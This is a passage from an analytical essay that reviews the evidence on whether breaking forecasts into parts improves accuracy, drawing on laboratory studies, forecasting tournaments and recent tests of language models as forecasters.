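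### Estimating probabilities

Decomposition can't improve most probability estimates as much as it improved the estimates for car accidents, because a probability can't be higher than 1. Very small probabilities leave more room for error. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of an American's chance of dying of botulism in the next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. Few forecasts about AI milestones are that extreme.

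The experiment closest to a chain of AI forecasts found no benefit from decomposition. In Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*, 36 people forecast real events. They gave direct probabilities for combinations of events, and also the separate and conditional probabilities needed to calculate them. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones and no better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. Wright and colleagues had expected combinations to be harder to forecast directly than single events, but found very little difference. The consistency, coherence and accuracy of a person's forecasts were also less closely related than they had expected. With only 36 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

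*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, by Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, reports the opposite result. They gave graduate business students 32 general-knowledge questions in two experiments. For some questions, students judged the probability of the answer directly. For others, they judged the probability of a related event, then the probability of the answer if that event happened and if it didn't. The probabilities calculated from these judgments were more accurate than the direct ones on a quadratic score (the same type of measure as the Brier score), and they changed less when students retook the questionnaire.

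Wright and colleagues multiplied probabilities, as in a chain, while Kleinmuntz and colleagues averaged conditional probabilities, as in a scenario mixture. Random errors partly cancel in an average but accumulate in a product, so in theory averaging should improve accuracy, while multiplying might not. But one experiment used real forecasts and the other used facts that someone could look up, so the type of decomposition may not fully explain the difference in results.

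Kleinmuntz and colleagues also attributed the gain to less extreme answers. For example, a student who is 95% sure of answers that are right only 75% of the time would have an average quadratic score of 0.23. If working through a related event lowered the student's confidence to 85%, the score would improve to 0.20. But if a cautious forecaster who gives 80% to events that happen 90% of the time made the same ten-point shift, to 70%, the score would worsen from 0.10 to 0.13. Scenario mixtures may therefore help overconfident forecasters most.

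Other researchers have compared the two methods for whole probability distributions, in which people say how likely different values of a quantity are. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, found that decomposition improved neither accuracy nor calibration, although participants reported that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) found decomposition more accurate for three quantities, including the sales of a chain of drug stores in Hawaii. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that all three had at least eight digits, which fits their rule about extreme values. For the same reason, the study offers little support for decomposing an ordinary probability.

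*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) reports a newer experiment on forecasts of what an opponent will do, which were also the subject of the simulation in which decomposed forecasts seemed 2,500 times less variable than direct ones. Participants first gave a direct probability and then answered questions about the parts, and the researchers combined these answers in four ways. The direct forecasts had better Brier scores than those from one of the four methods, labelled EUM, across almost the whole range of scores. EUM did worse despite the advantage that participants had more time to think about the problem before answering questions about its parts than before giving the direct forecast.

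### Software projects and sales forecasts

In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen studied seven teams from the Norwegian branch of a large IT consultancy. Each team had a project manager and one or two developers, and estimated the work needed for two real projects, one as a whole (top-down) and the other by adding up estimates for its activities (bottom-up). The projects took 1,340 and 766 hours.

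On average, the bottom-up estimates were off by 23% for the larger project and 31% for the smaller one, while the top-down, or direct, estimates were off by 45% and 55%. Two of the seven top-down estimates were off by only 12%, and they came from the two teams that remembered similar past projects and how long they had taken. The estimates from the other five teams, which did not recall such projects, were off by 67% on average.

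This seems to favour decomposition for AI milestones, since few of them have close precedents. But the bottom-up teams had about 90 minutes to discuss and the top-down teams about 60, and most participants were used to working bottom-up. The bottom-up teams also spent 49% of their discussion on understanding the project, compared with 31% for the top-down teams. Some or all of the bottom-up teams' advantage may have come from extra time and attention.

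The teams were equally overconfident with both methods. On average, they thought their ranges had an 86% chance of including the true number of hours, but only 43% of the ranges did. Connolly and Dean, in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, found an even bigger gap when programming students estimated their own working times. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1% tails of the students' estimates, and breaking the projects into subtasks did not widen the ranges. Jørgensen notes that decomposition made Connolly and Dean's students' estimates more accurate in one experiment but not in another, and that in a study by Kjetil Moløkken, professionals who estimated bottom-up were more over-optimistic.

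In sales forecasting, relationships between the parts can determine whether decomposed or direct estimates are more accurate. In *The Sum and Its Parts*, Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas had about a thousand undergraduates forecast demand for two products over 30 periods, after seeing 80 periods of past demand. Some forecast the total directly, and others forecast each product separately. The researchers varied whether lasting changes in the two products' demand moved together or in opposite directions, and did the same for temporary changes. The table shows the average error in the total for individuals who each forecast both products, people who forecast the total directly, and the best statistical method.

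| Lasting changes | Temporary ups and downs | Sum of two forecasts | Direct forecast | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 84.0 | 88.7 | 70.9 |
| Together | Together | 120.4 | 124.4 | 97.9 |
| Opposite | Opposite | 45.4 | 19.2 | 17.6 |
| Together | Opposite | 74.8 | 70.6 | 60.2 |
| Opposite | Together | 92.4 | 86.3 | 70.9 |

When the two products were unrelated, adding up separate forecasts was slightly more accurate than forecasting the total directly, because some of the random errors cancelled. When the products moved in opposite directions, the total hardly varied, and people who forecast it directly made less than half the error of people who forecast each product separately, who had to predict swings that made no difference to the total.

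In the last two rows, direct forecasts had lower average errors. If the products share lasting changes but not temporary ones, a jump in both at once suggests a lasting change. People who forecast the products separately ignored this information because they looked at only one product at a time, a habit that Kremer and colleagues call tunnel vision. The researchers repeated these two cases with 44 MBA students and 23 professional forecasters from a large American company, and direct forecasts again had lower average errors in both groups.

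Splitting an AI milestone by which company reaches it first resembles the case in which the products move in opposite directions, because anything that makes one company more likely to be first makes the others less likely. The chance that someone reaches the milestone by 2030 may be steadier and easier to judge than each company's chance of being first. The comparison is loose, since the students were extending lines on a graph, but it fits the finding that people overestimate the chances of competing outcomes when they judge them one at a time.

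When the two products moved together, errors were lower if different people forecast them (111.7) than if the same person forecast both (120.4). One person's errors on the two products tend to go in the same direction, so they cancel less.

### How far the results carry over to AI milestones

Most of the gains come from questions whose parts people partly know. Americans, for example, have a rough idea of the size of the U.S. population and of an average family. Henrion and colleagues gave their participants the population, and MacGregor and Armstrong recommend using the true figure for any part that someone can look up. Some AI forecasts allow this, as when a forecaster estimating how much computing power the largest training run will use in 2028 looks up the current output of chip factories. But forecasters cannot look up a comparable figure for a step that depends on earlier steps having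 succeeded.

Few studies have tested the kind of calculation that AI forecasters use. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a post on a discussion forum, quotes the 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which found only a few studies comparing decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. One success in that review was Robert Edmundson's 1990 finding that people extended a time series more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random part separately. The post argues that this is very different from multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events. It proposes that four forecasters make 70 forecasts, with and without decomposition, in less than six hours. But an experiment this small could detect only a large benefit, because detecting a modest one can take hundreds of questions.

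A commenter on the post adds that decomposition is "highly confounded with effort", because breaking a question into parts makes people think about it for longer. A fair test would give both groups the same time and information. If extra thought explains the benefit, forecasters could get it by spending longer on a direct estimate, without the risk of compounding errors.

Many of the participants were students, but that may matter less than the short time between forecast and answer. The professional forecasters in the sales experiment showed the same pattern as the undergraduates, but they were predicting the next period and could see dozens of past periods. They learned the result after every forecast, so they could adjust. Someone forecasting an AI milestone for 2040 gets no such feedback until much of the work is done or it is clear that nobody is doing it.

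The almanac questions also came with breakdowns that were correct almost by definition. The number of families is the population divided by the average family size, so only the estimates of those two numbers could be wrong. A breakdown of an AI milestone can also leave out a route or a necessary step.

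## Evidence from forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people estimate the probabilities of the same real events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Most laboratory experiments on decomposition used almanac questions or imaginary cases, whereas tournament questions concern the future, so nobody can look up the answers. Organisers can also randomly assign people to different methods and compare their scores. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe these contests as a level playing field that reveals who gives more accurate probabilities on which topics.

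Much of the evidence comes from tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Five university teams forecast geopolitical events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, produced the best forecasts in the first two years and also ran experiments on its own forecasters.

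On a single question, the better method can easily do worse. One question in 2011 asked whether a clash with government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate (how often such events happen in a period of that length), and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 0.72 on it, while untrained people working alone scored 0.66, although the trained teams were more accurate overall. (The project used Brier's original scale, so all its scores appear here at half their published size.)

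### Training in scenarios and in probability

The experiment closest to a test of decomposition was in the tournament's first year. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees, and warned them against predicting too much change or giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. Probability training taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates, extrapolate trends, and watch for overconfidence and other biases.

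Both courses improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. The table averages the published scores of people who worked alone, people who could see the spread of others' forecasts, and people in teams. It covers only questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Training | Forecasts in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.138 |
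| Scenario | 0.193 | 0.185 | 0.135 |
| Probability | 0.185 | 0.167 | 0.118 |

Scenario training lowered forecasters' error by 9% in the first week but by only 1% or 2% after that, a difference small enough to come from rounding. Probability training lowered it by 11% to 14% throughout. Perhaps imagining alternatives helps most before much news has arrived. That would be encouraging for forecasts of AI milestones, most of which are still at that stage. But the forecasters chose which questions to answer, so these raw scores partly reflect how hard their questions were.

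Tetlock's earlier scenario exercises had made experts' forecasts worse. The new course probably did better because it warned people about the errors those exercises had produced.

The project's later results make the two courses harder to tell apart. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, reanalysed the first year using only people who had forecast on more than 30 questions. Scenario training reduced the Brier score by 11% and probability training by 10%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The sample had 384 people, compared with nearly 1,600 in the analysis by Mellers and colleagues. It may also favour training, because excluding people who answered few questions can leave a keener group among those who took a course. In the second year, the project merged the two courses, and the combined course reduced the score by 12%. Later versions reduced it by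 6% and 7%.

None of these gains can be attributed to decomposition alone, because the scenario course taught decision trees together with questioning assumptions, looking for causes, and imagining best and worst cases. No group learned only to split a question and recombine the parts. By the third year, the project had reduced its advice to ten principles, none of which was to split a question.

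In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used in each explanation. Only the use of comparison classes (groups of similar past events, which supply base rates) was statistically significantly associated with better scores. Considering other perspectives was associated with worse scores, and allowing for surprises had no significant association with scores. Chang and colleagues warned against concluding that the other principles were useless, because the project had designed them to work together.

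### What accurate forecasters write

Forecasters' written rationales also give evidence about their methods. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to score 27,507 rationales by 485 online workers in a 2019 tournament and another 69,263 from the Good Judgment Project.

The software estimated how likely it was that each text used a comparison class and how much its writer weighed conflicting views. The researchers call the weighing of conflicting views dialectical complexity, and distinguish it from listing many reasons for one side. They then compared each forecaster's average scores with that person's accuracy.

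| Feature of the rationales | Correlation with accuracy, 2019 tournament | Correlation with accuracy, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in accuracy between people. Longer rationales were also associated with better forecasts, but this correlation was significantly weaker than those in the table. In the 2019 data, people who used more words about the future, such as "will" and "soon", were slightly less accurate.

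The study didn't measure whether forecasters broke questions into steps, cases or scenarios in their rationales, so it can't show whether better forecasters do this more often. A forecaster who weighs the case for and against an event divides up the evidence but doesn't necessarily give any part a probability.

These links are all correlational. Able people may both forecast well and write balanced rationales, or people with more time may do both. The training experiments come closer to showing a cause, because forecasters randomly assigned to training used more comparison classes and were more accurate. But training changed several habits at once, so the improvement may have come from a different one.

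Self-reports are even weaker evidence. In the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters' reports of using comparison classes correlated at only 0.29 with the software's scores. The software's scores also predicted accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.15 for the self-reports.

Tournaments may also leave too little time for careful decomposition. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that nearly all tournaments have at least 30 questions, because it takes that many to identify the best forecasters. Spending ten hours on each would take a forecaster at least 300 hours.

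### Repairing incoherent forecasts

Tournaments and related experiments have also tested collecting both a direct estimate and estimates for the scenarios it is broken into, then adjusting all the numbers until they are consistent, instead of replacing the direct estimate with a calculated one. Unlike most of the evidence on training, this work isolates the effect of making forecasts follow the rules of probability.

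The first step is to ask the same person about an event, its parts and perhaps its complement (the event not happening). Suppose a forecaster gives these three answers about a milestone:

- An American company will reach it first, by 2030: 0.30
- Someone else will reach it first, by 2030: 0.20
- Someone will reach it by 2030: 0.35

The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.50.

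The second step is to find the nearest coherent numbers, meaning those with the smallest total of squared changes. The gap here is 0.15, so each number moves by a third of that, or 0.05. The two parts fall to 0.25 and 0.15, and the whole rises to 0.40. If the forecaster also put the chance that nobody will reach the milestone at 0.55, the nearest coherent numbers would be 0.26, 0.16, 0.42 and 0.58.

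For an event with k exclusive parts, a direct estimate c and parts that add up to S, the corrected probability is

c + (S − c)/(k + 1)

as long as no number would fall below 0 or rise above 1. With two parts, the direct estimate therefore has twice the weight of the sum. With five parts, it has five times the weight. Hill's search planners, for example, gave a 0.19 chance that the lost hunter had left the search area, but their probabilities for five ways out added up to 0.72. Applied to these averages, the correction yields 0.28.

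Predd and colleagues prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) that for every incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. The example illustrates this, with the squared error on the milestone forecast alone in the third and fourth columns.

| What happens by 2030 | Total squared error on all three answers, before | After | Error on the milestone, before | After |
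|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reaches the milestone | 0.2525 | 0.2450 | 0.1225 | 0.1600 |
| An American company is first | 0.9525 | 0.9450 | 0.4225 | 0.3600 |
| Someone else is first | 1.1525 | 1.1450 | 0.4225 | 0.3600 |

The total squared error of the three answers falls by 0.0075 in every case, but the forecast of the milestone itself gets worse if nobody reaches it. Raising that forecast from 0.35 to 0.40 improves it on average only if the true probability is above 0.375.

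The method also assumes that each number is equally likely to be wrong. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) mentions an earlier study in which students' separate probabilities for terrorist attacks by Al Qaeda and by others added up to 2.4 times their probability for any attack. Correcting such a forecast would raise the direct estimate by almost half. If asking about the parts separately had inflated their probabilities, the correction would make a sound direct estimate too high.

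Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, discuss a measure from information theory that can be used instead of squared distance, and propose using it to merge several experts' forecasts into one coherent set.

### Giving coherent people more weight

The third step is to combine the corrected forecasts of many people, giving more weight to those who needed less correction. In the example, the forecaster's distance from coherence is the square root of the summed squared changes, or 0.087. One common rule, which Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, compare with two others, gives a person at distance d the weight

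e^(−βd)

where β sets how severely the rule penalises incoherence. At β = 10, this forecaster gets a weight of 0.42, while a perfectly coherent one gets 1. If the coherent forecaster puts the milestone at 0.20, the weighted average is 0.26 instead of the simple average of 0.30.

Several studies have found gains from these steps, although they measured them against different baselines.

- Predd and colleagues developed the method in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), partly so that experts could skip questions they didn't feel able to answer. It improved group forecasts of sports and economic events.
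- Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, used nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their credibility improved accuracy over correction without weights.
- Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, reported improvements of up to 30% over a simple average when they both corrected and weighted the judgments.
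- Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, found that correction always improved accuracy. Weighting helped more on the questions that had supplied the weights than on unrelated ones.

Mandel and colleagues reported the largest gain. Fifty British intelligence analysts used base rates and 12 clues to judge which of four tribes a detainee in an imaginary region belonged to. Correcting their probabilities and then averaging across analysts reduced the mean absolute error by 61%. That figure combines both steps, and averaging several people's judgments usually helps by itself.

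The same experiment tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a popular technique for breaking up an analysis. An analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, then scores each hypothesis by adding up only the ratings that count against it. Analysts trained in the technique were slightly less accurate than those without the training. Because the technique doesn't combine its ratings by the rules of probability, this result is not evidence against decomposition methods that do.

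Collins and colleagues investigated why weighting people by their coherence works, using general-knowledge judgments from 58 students. In the best case, weighting reduced the error by 21.4% compared with an unweighted average of the corrected judgments. It worked better when about 60 questions separated the related statements, because people who were guessing had forgotten their earlier numbers by then, while people who knew the answer were still coherent. The gains were small or absent when the researchers weighted people by their coherence on other questions.

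Weighting people's judgments by coherence can offer less for AI milestones than for factual questions, such as who first walked on the moon, because nobody knows whether AGI will exist in 2040. Someone who answers 0.5 to both a statement and its opposite would also get full weight without knowing anything.

Coherence seems to predict skill at real forecasting. Ho and colleagues gave their coherence questionnaire to people in three forecasting tournaments with incentives for accuracy. People with higher scores were more accurate in all three, and the questionnaire predicted accuracy better than any of the other personal or demographic measures. A question about the probability of either of two events tests reasoning, not knowledge of world politics, so the result suggests that skill with probabilities itself helps people forecast, though this too is only a correlation.

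### Replacing a large question with smaller ones

Organisers can also split a question before anyone forecasts it. For example, Tetlock and Scoblic propose attaching short-term questions to scenarios, so that forecasters learn within months how well they predicted the smaller events. The Good Judgment questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and trained forecasters answered them more accurately than untrained ones.

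Accuracy on the small questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on the large one. Take the forecaster who gives slow, moderate and rapid AI progress probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the milestone a probability of 0.255. Suppose a question about next year's benchmark scores has a 0.8 chance of resolving yes if progress is rapid and 0.4 otherwise. A yes would raise the probabilities of rapid progress and the milestone to 0.33 each. A no would lower them to 0.08 and 0.19. If all these probabilities are right, knowing the answer reduces the expected Brier score of the milestone forecast from 0.190 to 0.185.

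That is a small gain for one question, but a good cluster would have many questions. The gain depends on the 0.8 and 0.4 figures that link the small question to the scenario. If the true chance of a yes were the same under every scenario, the answer would be no evidence about the milestone, and even a perfect forecast of the benchmark would move the larger forecast without justification. A conditional tree, which arranges questions by how much their answers would change a forecast, relies on the same kind of link.

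Tournaments can only partly test conditional forecasts, because a forecast gets no score if its condition isn't met. The Good Judgment Project asked some conditional questions, each with two possible conditions and two outcomes. But it needed dozens of resolved questions each year to compare its training methods, and a forecast linking benchmark scores to rapid AI progress would be tested only once. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI among other threats, asked about dates as late as 2100, so some of its forecasts may not be scored for decades.

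## Tests on language models that forecast

Researchers can ask a language model for a direct estimate in one conversation and for estimates of each part in others, because the model starts each new conversation with no memory of the last. In a forecasting tournament, a person asked the same question twice could be influenced by their first answer. Researchers can also repeat the test on hundreds of questions for little money. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, put 1,890 questions to one small model for 62 cents.

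### Leaked answers and unequal prompts

A test on past events is a poor measure of forecasting skill if the model already knows the outcomes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a model may have learned the answers in training, or may receive information that a forecaster could not have had at the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives such leaks as one reason to doubt claims that models forecast as well as people.

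Leaked answers can also distort a comparison between methods. A model whose training data includes an election result will give an excellent direct estimate, and splitting the question can only make it worse. But if the model searches the web separately for each part, splitting gives it more chances to find a leaked answer. The best protection is to use questions whose answers emerged after the model's training data ended. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used such questions, limited web searches to pages published before each question came out, and blocked prediction markets.

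A prompt (the text that tells a model what to do) can also change more than the forecasting method. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found that breaking questions into sub-questions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. But the system also researched the sub-questions two days after the main research, so the 6.4% gain may come from more and newer information. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, averaging ten direct forecasts of the same question improved the score by 6.6% without decomposition.

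Some decomposition prompts produce answers that may inform a forecast but that the rules of probability can't combine into one. For example, a prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tells the model to split a question into factual components. For a question about whether a company will go bankrupt, these include its revenue and the state of the broader market.

### Changing the instructions

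*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 prompts against a plain request for a probability. Four models from 2024 answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a collection drawn from prediction markets and public data. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended.

With 37 comparisons, one or two would look significant by chance alone, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The table shows the change in Brier score for seven of the prompts. Negative numbers are improvements.

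| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in the event | −0.014 | 0.13 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 | 0.25 |
| Split the time before the deadline into periods and combine them | −0.008 | 0.40 |
| Imagine scenarios in which the event does and doesn't happen | −0.007 | 0.41 |
| Split the event into parts ("event decomposition") | +0.007 | 0.47 |
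| Estimate the main components and combine them ("Fermi estimate") | +0.008 | 0.40 |
| Start from a prior probability and update it on each piece of information | +0.030 | <0.001 |

(The paper's own "adjusted" p-values are higher, apparently because it applies the correction twice. The same prompts are significant either way.)

None of the decomposition prompts made a significant difference. The uncertainty range for event decomposition runs from an improvement of about 0.004 to a worsening of about 0.018, so this experiment nearly rules out a useful gain from that prompt. Splitting by time might still help by as much as 0.019. In a simpler analysis, base rates and frequencies helped significantly, but that analysis treated four models' answers to the same question as independent evidence.

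The models also had little skill to improve. Their average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5. They had no web search, so when told to update on each piece of information, they had to supply that information from memory. This instruction also moved their forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 19.9 points, compared with 13.4 for the plain question. Event decomposition did the same to a lesser extent (16.7 points). In Kleinmuntz and colleagues' experiments, decomposition instead helped by making answers less extreme.

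In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested longer prompts and added two models that reason at length before answering. Only one prompt, written by expert human forecasters, had a significant effect, and it made forecasts worse by 0.023. It asks the model to think of two or three related statements, give the odds of the event if each is true, and settle on a final number. This resembles a scenario mixture, but the model never estimates how likely the related statements are or what the odds would be if they were false, so it can't calculate a weighted average.

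### Judging each piece of evidence separately

A forecaster can also split up the evidence instead of the event. In September 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, presented a method of this kind called Likelihood Elicitation and Aggregation for Probabilistic forecasting. (It has no connection with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey that shares its acronym.) The usual approach is to give a model all the evidence at once and ask for a forecast. In the new method, the model sees one piece of evidence at a time and reports only how strongly that piece supports each possible outcome. A fixed formula turns these reports into numbers and combines them with a starting probability, or prior:

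P(outcome | evidence) ∝ P(outcome) × L₁(outcome) × L₂(outcome) × … × Lₙ(outcome)

Each L is a likelihood, the probability of one piece of evidence if the outcome is true. Suppose the prior for an AI milestone is 0.2, or odds of 0.25. A company's announcement is three times as likely if the milestone is coming as if it isn't, a benchmark result is twice as likely, and news of a chip shortage is half as likely. The odds become 0.25 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75, or a probability of 0.43.

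This multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is fixed. If two news articles report the same announcement, counting both raises the probability to 0.69. Chen and colleagues therefore group evidence from a common source and keep one item from each group.

The study gave both methods identical evidence and tested five models. On the composite score of FutureX, a forecasting benchmark, the new method gained between 3.6 and 18.1 points out of 100. The Brier score improved clearly for three models and barely changed for the other two. On a smaller set of questions, the study also checked whether the prior or the extra computing explained the gain.

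| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One joint prediction | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Joint prediction, given the same prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Average of two joint predictions, given the same prior | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Evidence judged separately | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| Evidence judged separately, without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |

Of the 0.063 improvement, about 0.018 comes from the prior, almost none from the extra computing, and the remaining 0.044 from judging the evidence separately and using the formula to combine the results. Without a prior, the method did worse than a single joint prediction. The benchmark also includes questions whose answers somebody could look up, so the scores don't measure forecasting alone.

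This is the best result so far for any form of decomposition in language models. The prompt that told models to update step by step failed, but it made the model do everything in one reply and without outside evidence. Chen and colleagues supplied real evidence, had the model make each judgment separately, and did the arithmetic outside the model.

### Direct answers against the model's own calculation

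Potash's experiment, from October 2026, is the closest to a pure test of the scenario mixture. It uses invented situations with exact probabilities, which removes the problem of leaked answers. In one, a textile plant may close by the end of the year, and three news sources with different track records disagree about it. The true probability of closure is 0.307. The model gives its direct estimate, and in separate conversations it judges whether one of the sources is careful or careless, and how likely the closure is in each case. With perfect judgments, the calculation gives

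0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash tested seven current models on questions of this kind. The errors in the table are distances from the truth in log odds. Near a probability of one half, an error of 0.4 is about ten percentage points.

| Model | Error of the direct estimate | Error of the calculated estimate | Cases where the calculation was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.33 | 47% |
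| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.37 | 0.44 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 43% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.73 | 0.66 | 49% |

For every model, decomposition was closer to the truth than the direct estimate less than half the time, and it reduced the average error only slightly for three of them. It failed because the parts were no easier to estimate than the overall probability. When the situations described likelihoods in words such as "usually" instead of numbers, the models' errors on scenario probabilities, conditional forecasts and direct estimates were about the same size.

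Making both estimates was still useful because a large gap between them was a warning. When the two were more than 0.5 apart in log odds, the direct estimate's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they nearly agreed. Part of this increase is unavoidable, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be near the truth. When the gap was this large, the calculation was closer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

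Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings, to separate noise from lasting disagreement. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between their two estimates. GLM's gap changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove most of it. Gemini's gap largely persisted across wordings, so averaging would not help.

### Do more coherent models forecast better?

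*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models on ten rules of probability, using real forecasting questions. It counted a violation when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, violated the chain rule in 41% of cases on one set of questions and 66% on another. It violated the law of total probability in 47% and 45% of cases on the same two sets.

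Models whose forecasts violated the chain rule less also tended to be more accurate. Across models, the correlation between chain-rule violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on one question set and 0.71 on the other. Violations of the law of total probability were almost uncorrelated with Brier scores (0.20 and −0.11). Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the chain-rule correlation. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, but this did not reliably make them more accurate.

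In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported a method that improves both. For each ForecastBench question, a model writes related ones, such as the opposite event or a full set of exclusive outcomes. GPT-5.1, with web search, forecasts each one separately. A smaller model, trained on past outcomes, then reads all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and revises the probabilities. On 1,587 test questions, the method improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. The researchers then removed or replaced one part of the method at a time.

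| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for incoherence in training | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Simple average of ten direct forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving to the nearest coherent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
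| Asking GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% |

Incoherence here means only that probabilities that should add up to 1 do not. The two methods that eliminated it either barely improved accuracy or reduced it. Dropping the related questions or the penalty for incoherence did not significantly change the Brier score, but removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. The improvement therefore came mainly from a trained model reading several lines of reasoning, and coherence was a separate benefit. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent numbers, a correction that researchers also apply to human forecasts, improved accuracy slightly.

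### How far the results carry over to people

Models make some of the same errors as people. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' repeated answers vary most for middling probabilities and least near 0 and 1, as theories of noisy human judgment predict. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that 19 models ranked probability words in the same order as people.

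Whether models overestimate the probabilities of possibilities judged separately, as the Tel Aviv physicians did, depends on the task. In Potash's test, the models' separate probabilities typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%, but each situation spelled out all the possibilities. In Yuan and colleagues' test on real events, the total of GPT-5.1's forecasts for a set of exclusive outcomes typically missed 100% by about 47 points. Asking about the opposite event also worsened the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.176. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models reliably handled exclusive and nested outcomes in prediction markets.

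The conjunction fallacy is less consistent in models than in people. When an event in Potash's study required several claims to all be true, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct estimate of its probability tended to be higher than the estimate built from its parts, as is usual for people. Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct estimate tended to be lower.

Thinking about the parts of a forecast may improve the direct estimate of the whole. Asking a model about each part in a separate conversation tests the calculation but leaves out this possible benefit of decomposition. A model that works through everything in one conversation is closer to a human forecaster, who can't forget the parts before judging the whole. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks for related probabilities in separate chats and then together in one. Schoenegger and colleagues' prompts kept all the steps in a single reply, and decomposition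 brought no clear gain with them.

These experiments can't show whether extra questions tire human judges, because models don't get tired. The models that Schoenegger and colleagues tested are also two years old, and the newest ones are more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimates differed from its calculations by 1.5 percentage points on average, so decomposition would change them little.

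## Surveys that ask AI experts about scenarios

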